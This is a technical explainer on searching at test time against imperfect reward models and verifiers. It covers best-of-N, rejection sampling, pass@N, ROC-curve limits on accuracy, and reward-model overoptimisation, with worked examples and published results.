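# Searching at test time against an imperfect reward model: how far the results can be trusted

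## What it means to search against a reward model, and what an oracle would add

Searching against a reward model can improve an AI system's output without retraining it. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can produce many different answers to the same question. A robot policy, the program that turns camera images into movements, can also propose many different actions. A second program, the reward model, scores these candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Researchers call this test-time scaling or inference scaling, because the extra computation goes into using a model rather than training it. How much it helps depends on the reward model, which is usually imperfect.

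The generator, which many papers call the base policy or reference policy, is the model that produces the candidates. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts candidates, such as unit tests that compare a program's output with the expected output, a simulator, or a second language model instructed to grade. A reward model is a verifier that learned its scoring from examples, and its score is a proxy for true quality. An oracle is an ideal verifier that always reports true quality.

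A word problem helps to distinguish these. It comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set, along with the method behind a lot of later work. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four batches of two dozen make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

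Suppose a weak generator makes four attempts, all invented for this example. In the first, it follows the steps above and gets 6. In the second, it takes a dozen to be ten, gets 80 cookies and answers 5. In the third, it ignores the dozens and answers half a cookie each. In the fourth, it adds the four to the two and gets 6. The first and fourth answers match the answer key. The key is therefore an oracle for the right number but not for sound reasoning. Most papers on maths use the key and call it the oracle.

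### How a reward model learns to score

Cobbe and colleagues used the answer key for their training problems to label data for a verifier. They trained a generator from the GPT-3 family for two passes over 7,500 problems, drew 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution right or wrong by its final number alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, they drew 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest, which improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The verifier gave no benefit when there were too few training problems, and they suspected that it was then fitting the correct answers instead of learning what correct reasoning looks like.

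Some of these labels are wrong from the start. The attempt that added four and two would enter the training set as a correct solution, a problem Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this to mean that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics rather than check the work thoroughly.

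Most outputs have no answer key at all. Nobody can mark a letter of condolence right or wrong, but people can usually say which of two letters they prefer, and a reward model can learn from such pairs. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each output y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and assumes that a person prefers output A to output B with probability

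P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become likely. For a pair in which the person preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the preferred output scores 2 points above the other, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, so the pairs the model ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training.

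This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves it unchanged, so a score of 3 on Beth's cookies and a score of 3 on another problem may not mean the same thing. This does no harm when choosing the best candidate for one prompt, but it matters a good deal when someone sets a single passing score for all prompts.

The two kinds of training data are not entirely separate, because preferences can be derived from correctness labels. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes how *V-STaR* (2024), a method for training verifiers on a model's own solutions, does this by sampling both right and wrong solutions.

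An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished output, while a process reward model scores each step of an unfinished solution. On the attempt that took a dozen to be ten, a good process reward model would give "eight dozen" a high score and "80 cookies" a low one, whereas an outcome reward model would only mark down the final answer of 5. Training a process reward model requires labels for every step, and human annotators are slow. V and colleagues describe the common substitute, in which a language model continues from a given step a fixed number of times, and the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right final answer. Many continuations from "eight dozen" would reach 6, but hardly any from "80 cookies" would. The label depends partly on the model that writes the continuations, since a weak model can fail even from a correct step.

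A generative judge is a verifier that uses a language model to write an assessment of a candidate before scoring it. Any learned verifier is trained on particular problems and particular generators' outputs. Distribution shift is any difference between those outputs and the ones the verifier scores later.

### Ways to search

Best-of-N draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues did exactly this with N = 100.

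Rejection sampling draws candidates one at a time until one scores above a set threshold, and returns that one. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROC-n-reroll* that this makes compute harder to control, because a stricter threshold means more draws, and that the draws are awkward to run in parallel. With an oracle and a generator that solves Beth's problem one time in five, rejection sampling takes five draws on average.

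Beam search keeps a handful of partial solutions, extends each by one step in several ways, scores the extensions (typically with a process reward model), keeps the best handful and repeats until the solutions are complete. In the problem about Beth's cookies, it could drop the "80 cookies" line at the second step, without generating a third step for it.

Majority voting, the usual baseline, uses no reward model and returns the final answer that appears most often. A common hybrid weights each vote by the reward model's score.

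When a verifier accepts or rejects outputs, accepting a wrong one is a false positive and rejecting a right one is a false negative. Loosening the threshold lets in more right outputs but also more wrong ones. The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. With an imperfect verifier, false positives can limit accuracy however many more outputs are sampled. More search can even reduce accuracy, which Cobbe and colleagues saw begin to fall beyond 400 candidates per problem. This is called overoptimisation, or inference-time reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising with more search while true quality falls.

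### Measuring the gap to an oracle

If the generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent draw, then all N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Best-of-N with an oracle has exactly this accuracy, because an oracle returns a correct candidate whenever the batch contains one. No other way of choosing from the same batch can be more accurate.

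Take p = 0.2 and N = 16 for Beth's cookies. Sixteen draws all fail with probability 0.8^16, which is 2.8%, so pass@16 is 97.2%. Choosing one of the 16 at random gives 20%, the same as drawing once. Now suppose a reward model picks a correct solution 60% of the time. That is three times the accuracy of a single draw, and it is also a long way short of what the batch offered. The share of the oracle gain captured puts both facts into one number:

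share = (accuracy after selection − single-sample accuracy) / (pass@N − single-sample accuracy).

In this example, the selector achieves (60 − 20) / (97.2 − 20), or about 52%, of the gain an oracle would achieve over a single draw. Random choice scores zero, an oracle scores 100%, and a selector that does worse than a single draw gets a negative share. The share means little without N, the number of draws, because N limits what any selector can achieve. With four draws instead of 16, pass@4 is 59%, so no selector could reach 60%.

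On a benchmark, p differs from problem to problem, so the average single-sample accuracy doesn't determine pass@16. A generator that solves every problem with probability 0.2 has a pass@16 of 97.2%. One that solves half the problems with probability 0.4 and never solves the other half has the same single-sample accuracy, but its pass@16 is about 50%. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained their generator for longer. Its accuracy on a single guess kept improving, while the fraction of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell sharply. They attributed the drop to overconfidence, which left too little variety among the samples, so they stopped training after two passes over the data.

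Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing n samples for each problem, with n larger than k, and counting the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that k samples picked at random from those n include at least one correct one. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging it over the problems gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. For a problem with 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, the chance is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

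### Ten thousand samples, and nobody to pick

The experiment that made the gap famous is now more than two years old and used models that are weak by present standards. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a dataset harder than GSM8K, using Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pass@N rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. (They call it coverage. Other work, especially theory, uses that word for how much probability the generator gives to the outputs a better policy would produce.)

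They then tried to choose an answer without the key, by majority vote, by best-of-N with a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The reward model, ArmoRM, ranked high for reasoning on RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. Over the same range of sample sizes, the best result rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples (several hundred, according to the paper's abstract), and the gap to the oracle grew from 42 percentage points to 57. At 10,000 samples, selection captured at most 42% of the oracle's gain over a single sample. That upper bound assumes, unrealistically, that a single sample is never right, and any single-sample accuracy above zero makes the share smaller.

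The vote plateaus because it converges on the generator's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Say the generator gives the correct answer to Beth's problem, 6, in 20% of draws, gives 5 in 30%, and scatters the rest over other numbers. With 16 draws, the vote sometimes lands on 6 by luck. With 1,000, it lands on 5 nearly every time, although a correct solution is almost certainly among them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling and finds that the vote settles within a few dozen draws. After that, if the most common answer is wrong, further samples only make the vote more likely to return it.

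A reward model can, in principle, give a rare correct solution the top score. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them, which suggests that few were lucky guesses. On problems that the generator solved at most a tenth of the time, the reasoning was valid in 11 of 15 solutions, and 3 of the other 4 belonged to a single problem whose official answer was wrong. A verifier therefore had valid reasoning to recognise even in rare correct solutions, but ArmoRM mostly didn't recognise it. This result covers one reward model and one family of generators, and it doesn't establish how a better reward model would perform.

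Pass@N rose with the number of samples, and across most tasks and models its logarithm followed a power law, log(pass@N) ≈ a·N^b, with fitted constants a and b. A single problem doesn't follow this law, because the chance that all N samples fail, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially. Dorner and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work that benchmarks contain a long tail of very hard problems, and more of these get their first correct solution as N grows.

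Where a program could check the candidates, the rise in pass@N translated directly into more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting an issue as resolved if any attempt passed the tests. But Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues had test suites that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had official solutions that failed the official tests.

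A formal proof checker such as Lean is a much better approximation to an oracle. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note that any proof a checker accepts is guaranteed to be correct, and that rejecting some good proofs matters less because the generator can try again. Of the 20 papers in their survey of verifiers, 8 had an oracle, which was always a proof checker for mathematics. The others used unit tests, language models as judges and similar imperfect checks. A proof checker also works only on what is written in its formal language, so someone would first have to translate the problem about Beth's cookies, and the checker cannot check whether the translation is faithful.

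### Present use

Commercial systems have since adopted selection among parallel samples, mostly without an oracle. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with compute equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model, reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and kept improving beyond the limits of majority voting. The deployed model did not yet offer this. According to Dorner and colleagues, its successor Claude 4 uses best-of-N in a "high compute" mode. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that a coding agent improved from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five, using a reward model its developers trained to choose among attempts. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a looser method, in which the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine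 them before it answers. Google offered the Gemini 3 version to its Ultra subscribers. OpenAI's developer documentation, with GPT-6 Astra as its example, describes a "pro" mode that applies more model work before returning one answer, which need not involve parallel samples. Formal mathematics has proof checkers, but Dorner and colleagues write that a perfectly accurate verifier is not realistic in most domains. Insecure code can pass its tests, and flawed reasoning can reach the right number, as four plus two does in the Beth example.

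## How false positives cap accuracy when answers are right or wrong

Suppose a generator solves a problem 30% of the time, and a verifier accepts 60% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 draws, the verifier accepts about 180 of the 300 correct solutions and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Rejection sampling returns the first solution the verifier accepts, which is correct 180 times out of 250, or 72% of the time.

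Write p for the generator's accuracy on the problem, T for the verifier's true positive rate and F for its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the accuracy of rejection sampling is

T·p / (T·p + F·(1 − p)).

The denominator is the chance that the verifier accepts any one draw. Here it is 25%, so the search takes four draws on average.

Searching for longer doesn't raise the 72% accuracy. If the verifier rejects the first 50 solutions, the 51st is no more likely to be correct than the first was, and a false positive can still end the search. Stroebl and colleagues argue against unlimited resampling because a larger compute budget doesn't lower the probability that an accepted solution is wrong. That probability changes only with T, F or p. Accepting every correct solution would raise accuracy from 72% to 81%, and halving F to 5% instead would raise it to 84%. With a weaker generator, where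 p is 5% and T and F are unchanged, accuracy falls to 24%.

### What a stricter threshold can buy

A reward model gives a score, so its user can set a stricter threshold. That lowers both T and F, and accuracy improves only if F falls by a larger proportion than T. Before selection, the odds that a solution is correct are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by T/F. In the example, the odds start at 3 to 7 and T/F is 6, so the new odds are 18 to 7, which is the same 72%.

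As the threshold tightens, the search moves towards the bottom left corner of the ROC curve, where T and F both approach zero, and the ratio T/F approaches the slope of the curve at that corner. Call this slope s. Dorner and colleagues prove that with unlimited compute the accuracy of rejection sampling tends to

s·p / (s·p + 1 − p),

provided the curve starts at zero and is smooth there.

| Slope at the origin, s | Limit when p = 30% | Limit when p = 5% |
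|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 34% |
| 3 | 56% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 3% |

A slope of 10 means that a correct solution is ten times as likely as a wrong one to reach the very top scores. With a slope of 1, the top scores carry no information, so unlimited search is no more accurate than a single draw. With a slope of 0.5, wrong solutions are over-represented at the top, so the strictest selection does worse than no selection, however well the reward model ranks everything else. High accuracy requires a very steep slope, and reaching 99% from p = 30% would take an s of about 231.

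The search can exceed this limit only if some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one. The curve then starts above zero, and a threshold between those solutions' scores and the highest wrong score gives 100% accuracy with a finite number of draws. If a tenth of the correct solutions score this high and p is 30%, the search takes about 33 draws on average.

Dorner and colleagues also consider reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing a fixed threshold and penalises it for moving away from the original generator. As the penalty approaches zero, the best possible trained model produces exactly the distribution that rejection sampling would. They cautiously suggest that the same formula may therefore limit what such training can achieve with a given verifier.

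### Best-of-N depends on the whole curve

Best-of-N has no threshold, but the ROC curve determines its accuracy too. With two draws, the arithmetic is short. Both are correct with probability p², and then the choice doesn't matter. One is correct and one wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and then the reward model has to rank them properly. The chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The accuracy of best-of-2 is therefore

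p² + 2p(1 − p)·AUROC.

If each answer has a probability p = 30% of being correct and the reward model's AUROC is 0.8, choosing the higher-scoring of two independent draws gives an accuracy of 42.6%. An oracle would reach 51%, so selection by the reward model achieves 60% of the oracle's gain over a single draw. With two draws, that share is 2·AUROC − 1 whatever p is.

For larger N, a single area is not enough. Best-of-N returns a wrong solution when one of the N draws is wrong and the other N − 1 all score lower. Let ψ(F) be the chance that a random draw scores below the threshold with false positive rate F:

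ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

Averaging over where the wrong solution might fall in the ranking gives the formula that Dorner and colleagues derive:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·N·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

With a perfect verifier, this expression reduces to pass@N. As N grows, the power N − 1 shrinks the integrand everywhere except near F = 0, so only the bottom left corner of the curve matters. Best-of-N therefore has the same limit as rejection sampling.

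Before reaching that limit, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is concave. A concave curve never gets steeper from left to right, which means that a higher score always makes a solution more likely to be correct. For example, the concave curve T = F^(1/4) has an AUROC of exactly 0.8. With p = 30%, best-of-2 reaches the 42.6% above, while rejection sampling with an average of two draws reaches 47%. Rejection sampling can stop after the first draw if it scores well and use more draws when the first ones score badly, whereas best-of-2 always draws twice.

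Concavity also settles whether more search can do harm. For right-or-wrong answers, the accuracy of best-of-N never falls with N when the curve is concave, so overoptimisation requires a curve that is not. (Graded quality, where one output can be slightly better than another, needs a different analysis.)

Even a rare kind of false positive can greatly reduce best-of-N accuracy when N is large. Suppose a reward model ranks every correct solution above every wrong one, except for one kind of wrong solution that it scores above everything else. This kind makes up 2% of draws, and p is still 30%. Best-of-N succeeds when the batch contains at least one correct solution and none of the flawed kind, which has probability 0.98^N − 0.68^N. This probability rises from 30% for one draw to about 80% for eight, then falls to 72% for 16 and 13% for 100. The reward model's AUROC is 0.97, which most people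 would consider excellent.

Rejection sampling does better here only with the right threshold. A threshold just low enough to accept every correct solution gives 94% accuracy with about three draws. The strictest threshold accepts only flawed solutions and gives 0% accuracy.

### Small runs do not predict large ones

Dorner and colleagues prove that, in general, you can't extrapolate from a reward model's performance with a few samples per problem to its performance with many, because the two depend on opposite ends of the ROC curve. A search that averages barely more than one draw uses a loose threshold, in the top right corner, and rejects only the worst-scoring solutions. A long search uses a strict threshold, in the bottom left corner. The curve can have almost any shape in one corner, whatever its shape in the other.

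Suppose the misjudged kind of solution in the invented case made up one draw in 1,000 instead of one in 50. Best-of-8 would then reach 93.5%, against 94.2% for an oracle, a difference that would be hard to detect on a benchmark of 500 problems. Best-of-1,000 would reach 37%, while the oracle would reach practically 100%.

Their theorem for best-of-N is stronger than this example. Given a reward model whose accuracy levels off below 100%, any number of draws n and any margin of error, there are two other reward models whose accuracy stays within that margin of the first model's for every N up to n. As N grows further, the accuracy of one goes to zero and the accuracy of the other goes to 100%. If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy cannot collapse, but the result at small N still puts no useful upper bound on the result at large N. For rejection sampling with a concave curve, if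 accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tried, a larger budget could bring anything from no further gain to perfect accuracy.

These are worst-case constructions, and real verifiers may not behave this way. Dorner and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and MATH500, a subset of the MATH problems, using models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama families as both generators and verifiers. The verifiers were language models prompted to reason through a solution and rate its correctness from 0 to 10, not trained reward models. In the main experiments, the score was the average of five ratings.

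The experiments used a handful of GSM8K questions, with 1,000 solutions sampled and scored for each. On one question, with Qwen3-1.7B as generator, the verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to three draws and then diverged. On another, with Llama-3.2-3B as generator, rejection sampling beat best-of-N at equal compute for both verifiers, although one verifier's ROC curve was not entirely concave. The formulas predicted accuracy there to within one percentage point. Because the same 1,000 solutions supplied both the ROC curves and the simulated searches, this match confirms that the algebra holds for real, coarse scores, but not that the result could be forecast from a smaller sample.

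Coarse scores also limit how strict a threshold can be. On a scale from 0 to 10, the strictest threshold is 10, and even with that threshold, rejection sampling often stopped after a few draws because so many solutions scored 10. Rejecting some of these solutions at random extends the sampling, but it uses more compute without improving accuracy.

The full-dataset experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as generator and two verifiers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. Rejection sampling drew at most 25 solutions per problem, and a problem with no accepted solution counted as wrong. On both datasets, rejection sampling did better than best-of-N at low compute, and best-of-N caught up as compute grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed the same at low compute but clearly differed at higher compute, so a developer who compared them on only a few samples would have seen no reason to choose the larger one.

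All the theorems concern one prompt at a time, and an average over a dataset can look different. Suppose s is 3 on every problem. If p is 30% throughout, the limit is 56%. If p is 60% on half of the problems and zero on the rest, the average single-sample accuracy is still 30%, but the limit is 82% on one half and zero on the other, or 41% overall. The slopes will also differ between problems. Neither an ROC curve that pools all the problems nor a single AUROC for the whole benchmark shows these differences.

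### Limiting how far selection moves from the generator

Unlimited search concentrates all its probability on the outputs that the verifier rates highest, including those the generator would hardly ever produce. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) study search that can move only a limited distance from the generator. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost, which here is the probability that the search has to replace the generator's first draw with something else.

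They express the limit as a number β. For each output that the search returns, divide its probability under the search by its probability under the generator. The average of this ratio over the returned outputs must not exceed β. A β of 1 leaves the generator as it is. Returning only correct solutions, in their original proportions, makes each of them 1/p times as likely, so with p = 30% it requires a β of at least 3.33. Below that value, even an oracle can reach only

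p + √(p(1 − p)(β − 1)).

With an imperfect verifier, accuracy falls short of this benchmark by

(benchmark − p)·(1 − αJ),

where J = T − F is Youden's index, a common summary of a classifier's quality, and α depends on β, on p and on how often the verifier accepts.

The verifier from the start of this section, with T = 60% and F = 10%, gives the following results when p = 30%:

| β | Best accuracy an oracle could reach | Accuracy with the verifier | Gap |
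|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 62% | 47% | 15 points |
| 3.33 | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| 4 or more | 100% | 72% | 28 points |

The gap first widens, then narrows a little, then stays constant. Mukherjee and colleagues call these the transport, policy improvement and saturation regimes. Accuracy rises throughout this example, but the gap widens at first because the benchmark rises faster. The gap narrows in the middle only when the verifier accepts a smaller share of draws than are truly correct (here 25% against 30%). A more permissive verifier accepts too many false positives for the gap to narrow.

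The final 72% is the same figure that Bayes' rule gave. Once β is large enough, the formula for the gap is algebraically equal to one minus the accuracy of ordinary rejection sampling, so loosening the limit does not avoid the errors caused by false positives.

Their analysis does change which method to use when the limit is tight. Ordinary rejection sampling never returns an output that the verifier rejects. In the example, this makes every accepted output four times as likely, which breaks any limit below β = 4. Mukherjee and colleagues propose variants that sometimes return a rejected output, so that the search stays within the limit and needs fewer draws. In simulations with Qwen3 models, each averaged over 5,000 runs, the gap followed the predicted curve. Using the variants requires knowing how often the verifier accepts the generator's outputs. Users typically don't know this in advance,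 and a wrong guess changed the results. They conclude that methods of this type suit tight limits and that best-of-N suits loose ones.

### Unit tests as the verifier

Stroebl and colleagues demonstrated the cap experimentally on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems with a few unit tests each. They used those tests as the verifier and treated HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same problems, as a nearly perfect check of correctness. If the extended tests also miss some errors, the true number of false positives is higher than reported.

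They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model, and 1,000 from the weakest of Cohere's Command models so that fewer problems had no passing program. They then calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. This share is the accuracy that rejection sampling would reach with an unlimited budget. They excluded 14 problems on which programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, leaving 150 problems and a verifier with no false negatives.

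Weaker generators had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, unlimited attempts would not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest of the now-old models tested. The same pattern appeared on MBPP+, a similar pair of test suites for simple programming tasks. Poor tests on a subset of problems caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

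One false positive was a program that was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It also converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests didn't catch this because they contained only whole numbers. Other false positives failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. False positives were also less likely than correct programs to follow instructions on naming and commenting.

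Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but Bayes' rule predicts a similar pattern even if it isn't. They plot the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which depends on how often the generator is right as well as on the false positive rate F. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Then 96% of accepted programs are correct for a generator that is right 87% of the time, and 37% for one that is right 13% of the time. Showing that weaker models' errors are harder to catch would require comparing F itself between models.

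In the paper's simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy (87% of attempts succeed) and 42% are hard (13% succeed). Later attempts are less trustworthy, even though each draw is independent, because a rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. The first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program that is accepted and an 11% chance of producing a false positive. If the tests reject it, the chance that the problem is easy drops from 58% to 17%. The two probabilities are then 26% and 19% for the second attempt after one rejection, and 15% and 21% for the third after two. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and at ten times as much it is better not to try at all.

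They ran the same calculation on the real programs, with a benefit of 1 for a correct program, nothing for giving up, and a penalty of between 0 and 8 for a false positive. They did not penalize compute, and they averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the 200 samples. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At lower penalties, the best number varied more between models. The share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those families. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also had no evidence on how much harm a false positive does in practice, and without it the optimum can't guide the choice of N.

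The verifier in these experiments is a set of human-written unit tests, not a learned model. The tests only pass or fail a program, so they can't be made stricter by raising a score threshold. A reward model can, but it also rejects some correct outputs, and its F may change from one generator to the next. The specific numbers therefore don't carry over to reward models, but Bayes' rule still applies at any threshold, and the longer searches go on without success, the more of them are on hard problems. To cancel that shift, a reward model's top scores would have to be much more reliable on hard problems than on easy ones.

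### Verification can still beat imitation

Verification can still be a good use of compute. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that methods with a verifier can improve faster than any method without one. They compare two ways to fine-tune a generator. An imitation method trains it on n correct solutions from an expert, without using scores. A verification method gets labels for n of the generator's own solutions, trains a verifier on those labels and then optimises the generator against that verifier. Because several verifiers may fit the labels about equally well, their algorithm optimises for the worst case among them.

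Their measure of success rewards speed as well as correctness. The generator has a budget of H tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) and earns a point for every token from the moment it reaches the right answer until the budget runs out. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution that reaches the right answer after 400 earns about 600 points, and one that never reaches it earns none.

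Let H be the token budget and n the number of training examples. In the worst case, any imitation method falls short of the best expert within a set distance of the generator by at least the order of H/√n. The verification method falls short by at most the order of H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall grows like √H for imitation but stays constant for verification. Intuitively, this is because correct solutions to the same problem can be short or long, and an imitator has to copy this mixture without knowing which solutions are better. The verification method can learn that from the labels.

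The proof assumes that the generator's correct solutions vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer, and that the generator has a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its own average. Setlur and colleagues report that common pre-trained models meet both conditions. When solutions vary less, imitation does well. The guaranteed advantage is also small. Ignoring constants, with a budget of 10,000 tokens it is about 100 points out of a possible 10,000, the same as reaching the answer 100 tokens sooner on average.

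The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Best-of-N search outperformed S1, a model trained by imitating another model's reasoning, across a range of token budgets. In a toy task where GPT-2 XL had to include a hidden five-token sequence in its output, reinforcement learning against a trained verifier outperformed imitation, and its lead grew as data and compute increased together.

Verification can have this relative advantage even when its accuracy is capped. In the example with p = 30% and s = 3, unlimited selection stops at 56%. If imitation training brought the same generator to 45%, verification would be 11 points more accurate but still wrong 44% of the time. The verifier also improves under the theorem, because its labelled data grow with the token budget and its error therefore shrinks relative to the largest possible reward. The limit from the ROC curve instead applies to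 a fixed verifier as the search gets longer. If the amount of labelled data stays fixed in the analysis of Setlur and colleagues, their bound on the verification method's shortfall grows in proportion to H.

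## Why more search can lower true quality

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N accuracy can fall as N grows only if the reward model's ROC curve is not concave. When quality is a matter of degree, as with letters of condolence, the size of the reward model's errors also matters.

An output's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the reward model's error. The highest-scoring output of 100 usually ranks first partly because it is very good and partly because the reward model overrated it. Its score therefore overestimates its true quality on average, even if the errors average zero across all the generator's outputs.

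In the simplest case, the score is true quality plus an independent error, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 100 scores then averages 3.55, but the true quality of that output averages only 1.77. Choosing by true quality from the same 100 outputs would give an average of 2.51. With 10,000 outputs, the highest score averages 5.45 and the true quality of that output averages 2.72, so more search still improves the output even though the overestimate grows.

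Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent bell curves with mean zero, an output with score u has an average true quality of

u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

A noisier reward model makes this fraction smaller but never negative. The shortfall is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Noise of this kind makes true quality rise less than the reward model's scores suggest, but it can't make true quality fall.

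### Errors with heavy tails

More search has a different effect if the reward model's errors are occasionally very large. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has a heavy tail, while one that follows a bell curve has a light tail.

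An output could score 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with ordinary quality and an error of 10. If errors follow the bell curve above, quality and error are about ten billion times as likely to both exceed 5 as error is to exceed 10. With the 1/x³ tail, error exceeds 10 in one of every 1,000 outputs, while quality and error both exceed 5 in about two of every billion. In that case, nearly every output with a very high score is an ordinary one that the reward model badly overrated.

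*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how the average quality of outputs that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, which amounts to rejection sampling with an ever stricter standard. The proofs assume that the reward model's error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted outputs grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average returns to what the generator produces without selection, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

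If the reward model's errors are independent of true quality, average quality can rise as the threshold gets stricter, then fall once it is very strict. It can't fall below the generator's own average, though, because for any given error, a better output is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

Errors that depend on quality can do damage even with light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores outputs perfectly unless their quality is within 1 of the average, where its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from that middle band, so the average quality of the accepted outputs cannot keep growing. (They give its limit as 0. The arithmetic gives 1, because the better outputs in the band need smaller errors to pass.)

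They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly like a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify, and an automated search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about errors rarer than about one in 16,000, which a very long search could still find.

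### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation. They needed true scores for many outputs, but human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true ones. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. The generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family that answered a broad range of written instructions.

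For each N, the proxy picked its favourite among N answers, and the gold model scored the winner. The gold score rose at first and later fell. The curve that fitted best was

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score over a single draw and d is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-N and the generator. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For each output that the search returns, take the logarithm of its probability under the search divided by its probability under the generator, and average over the returned outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated it as log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms.

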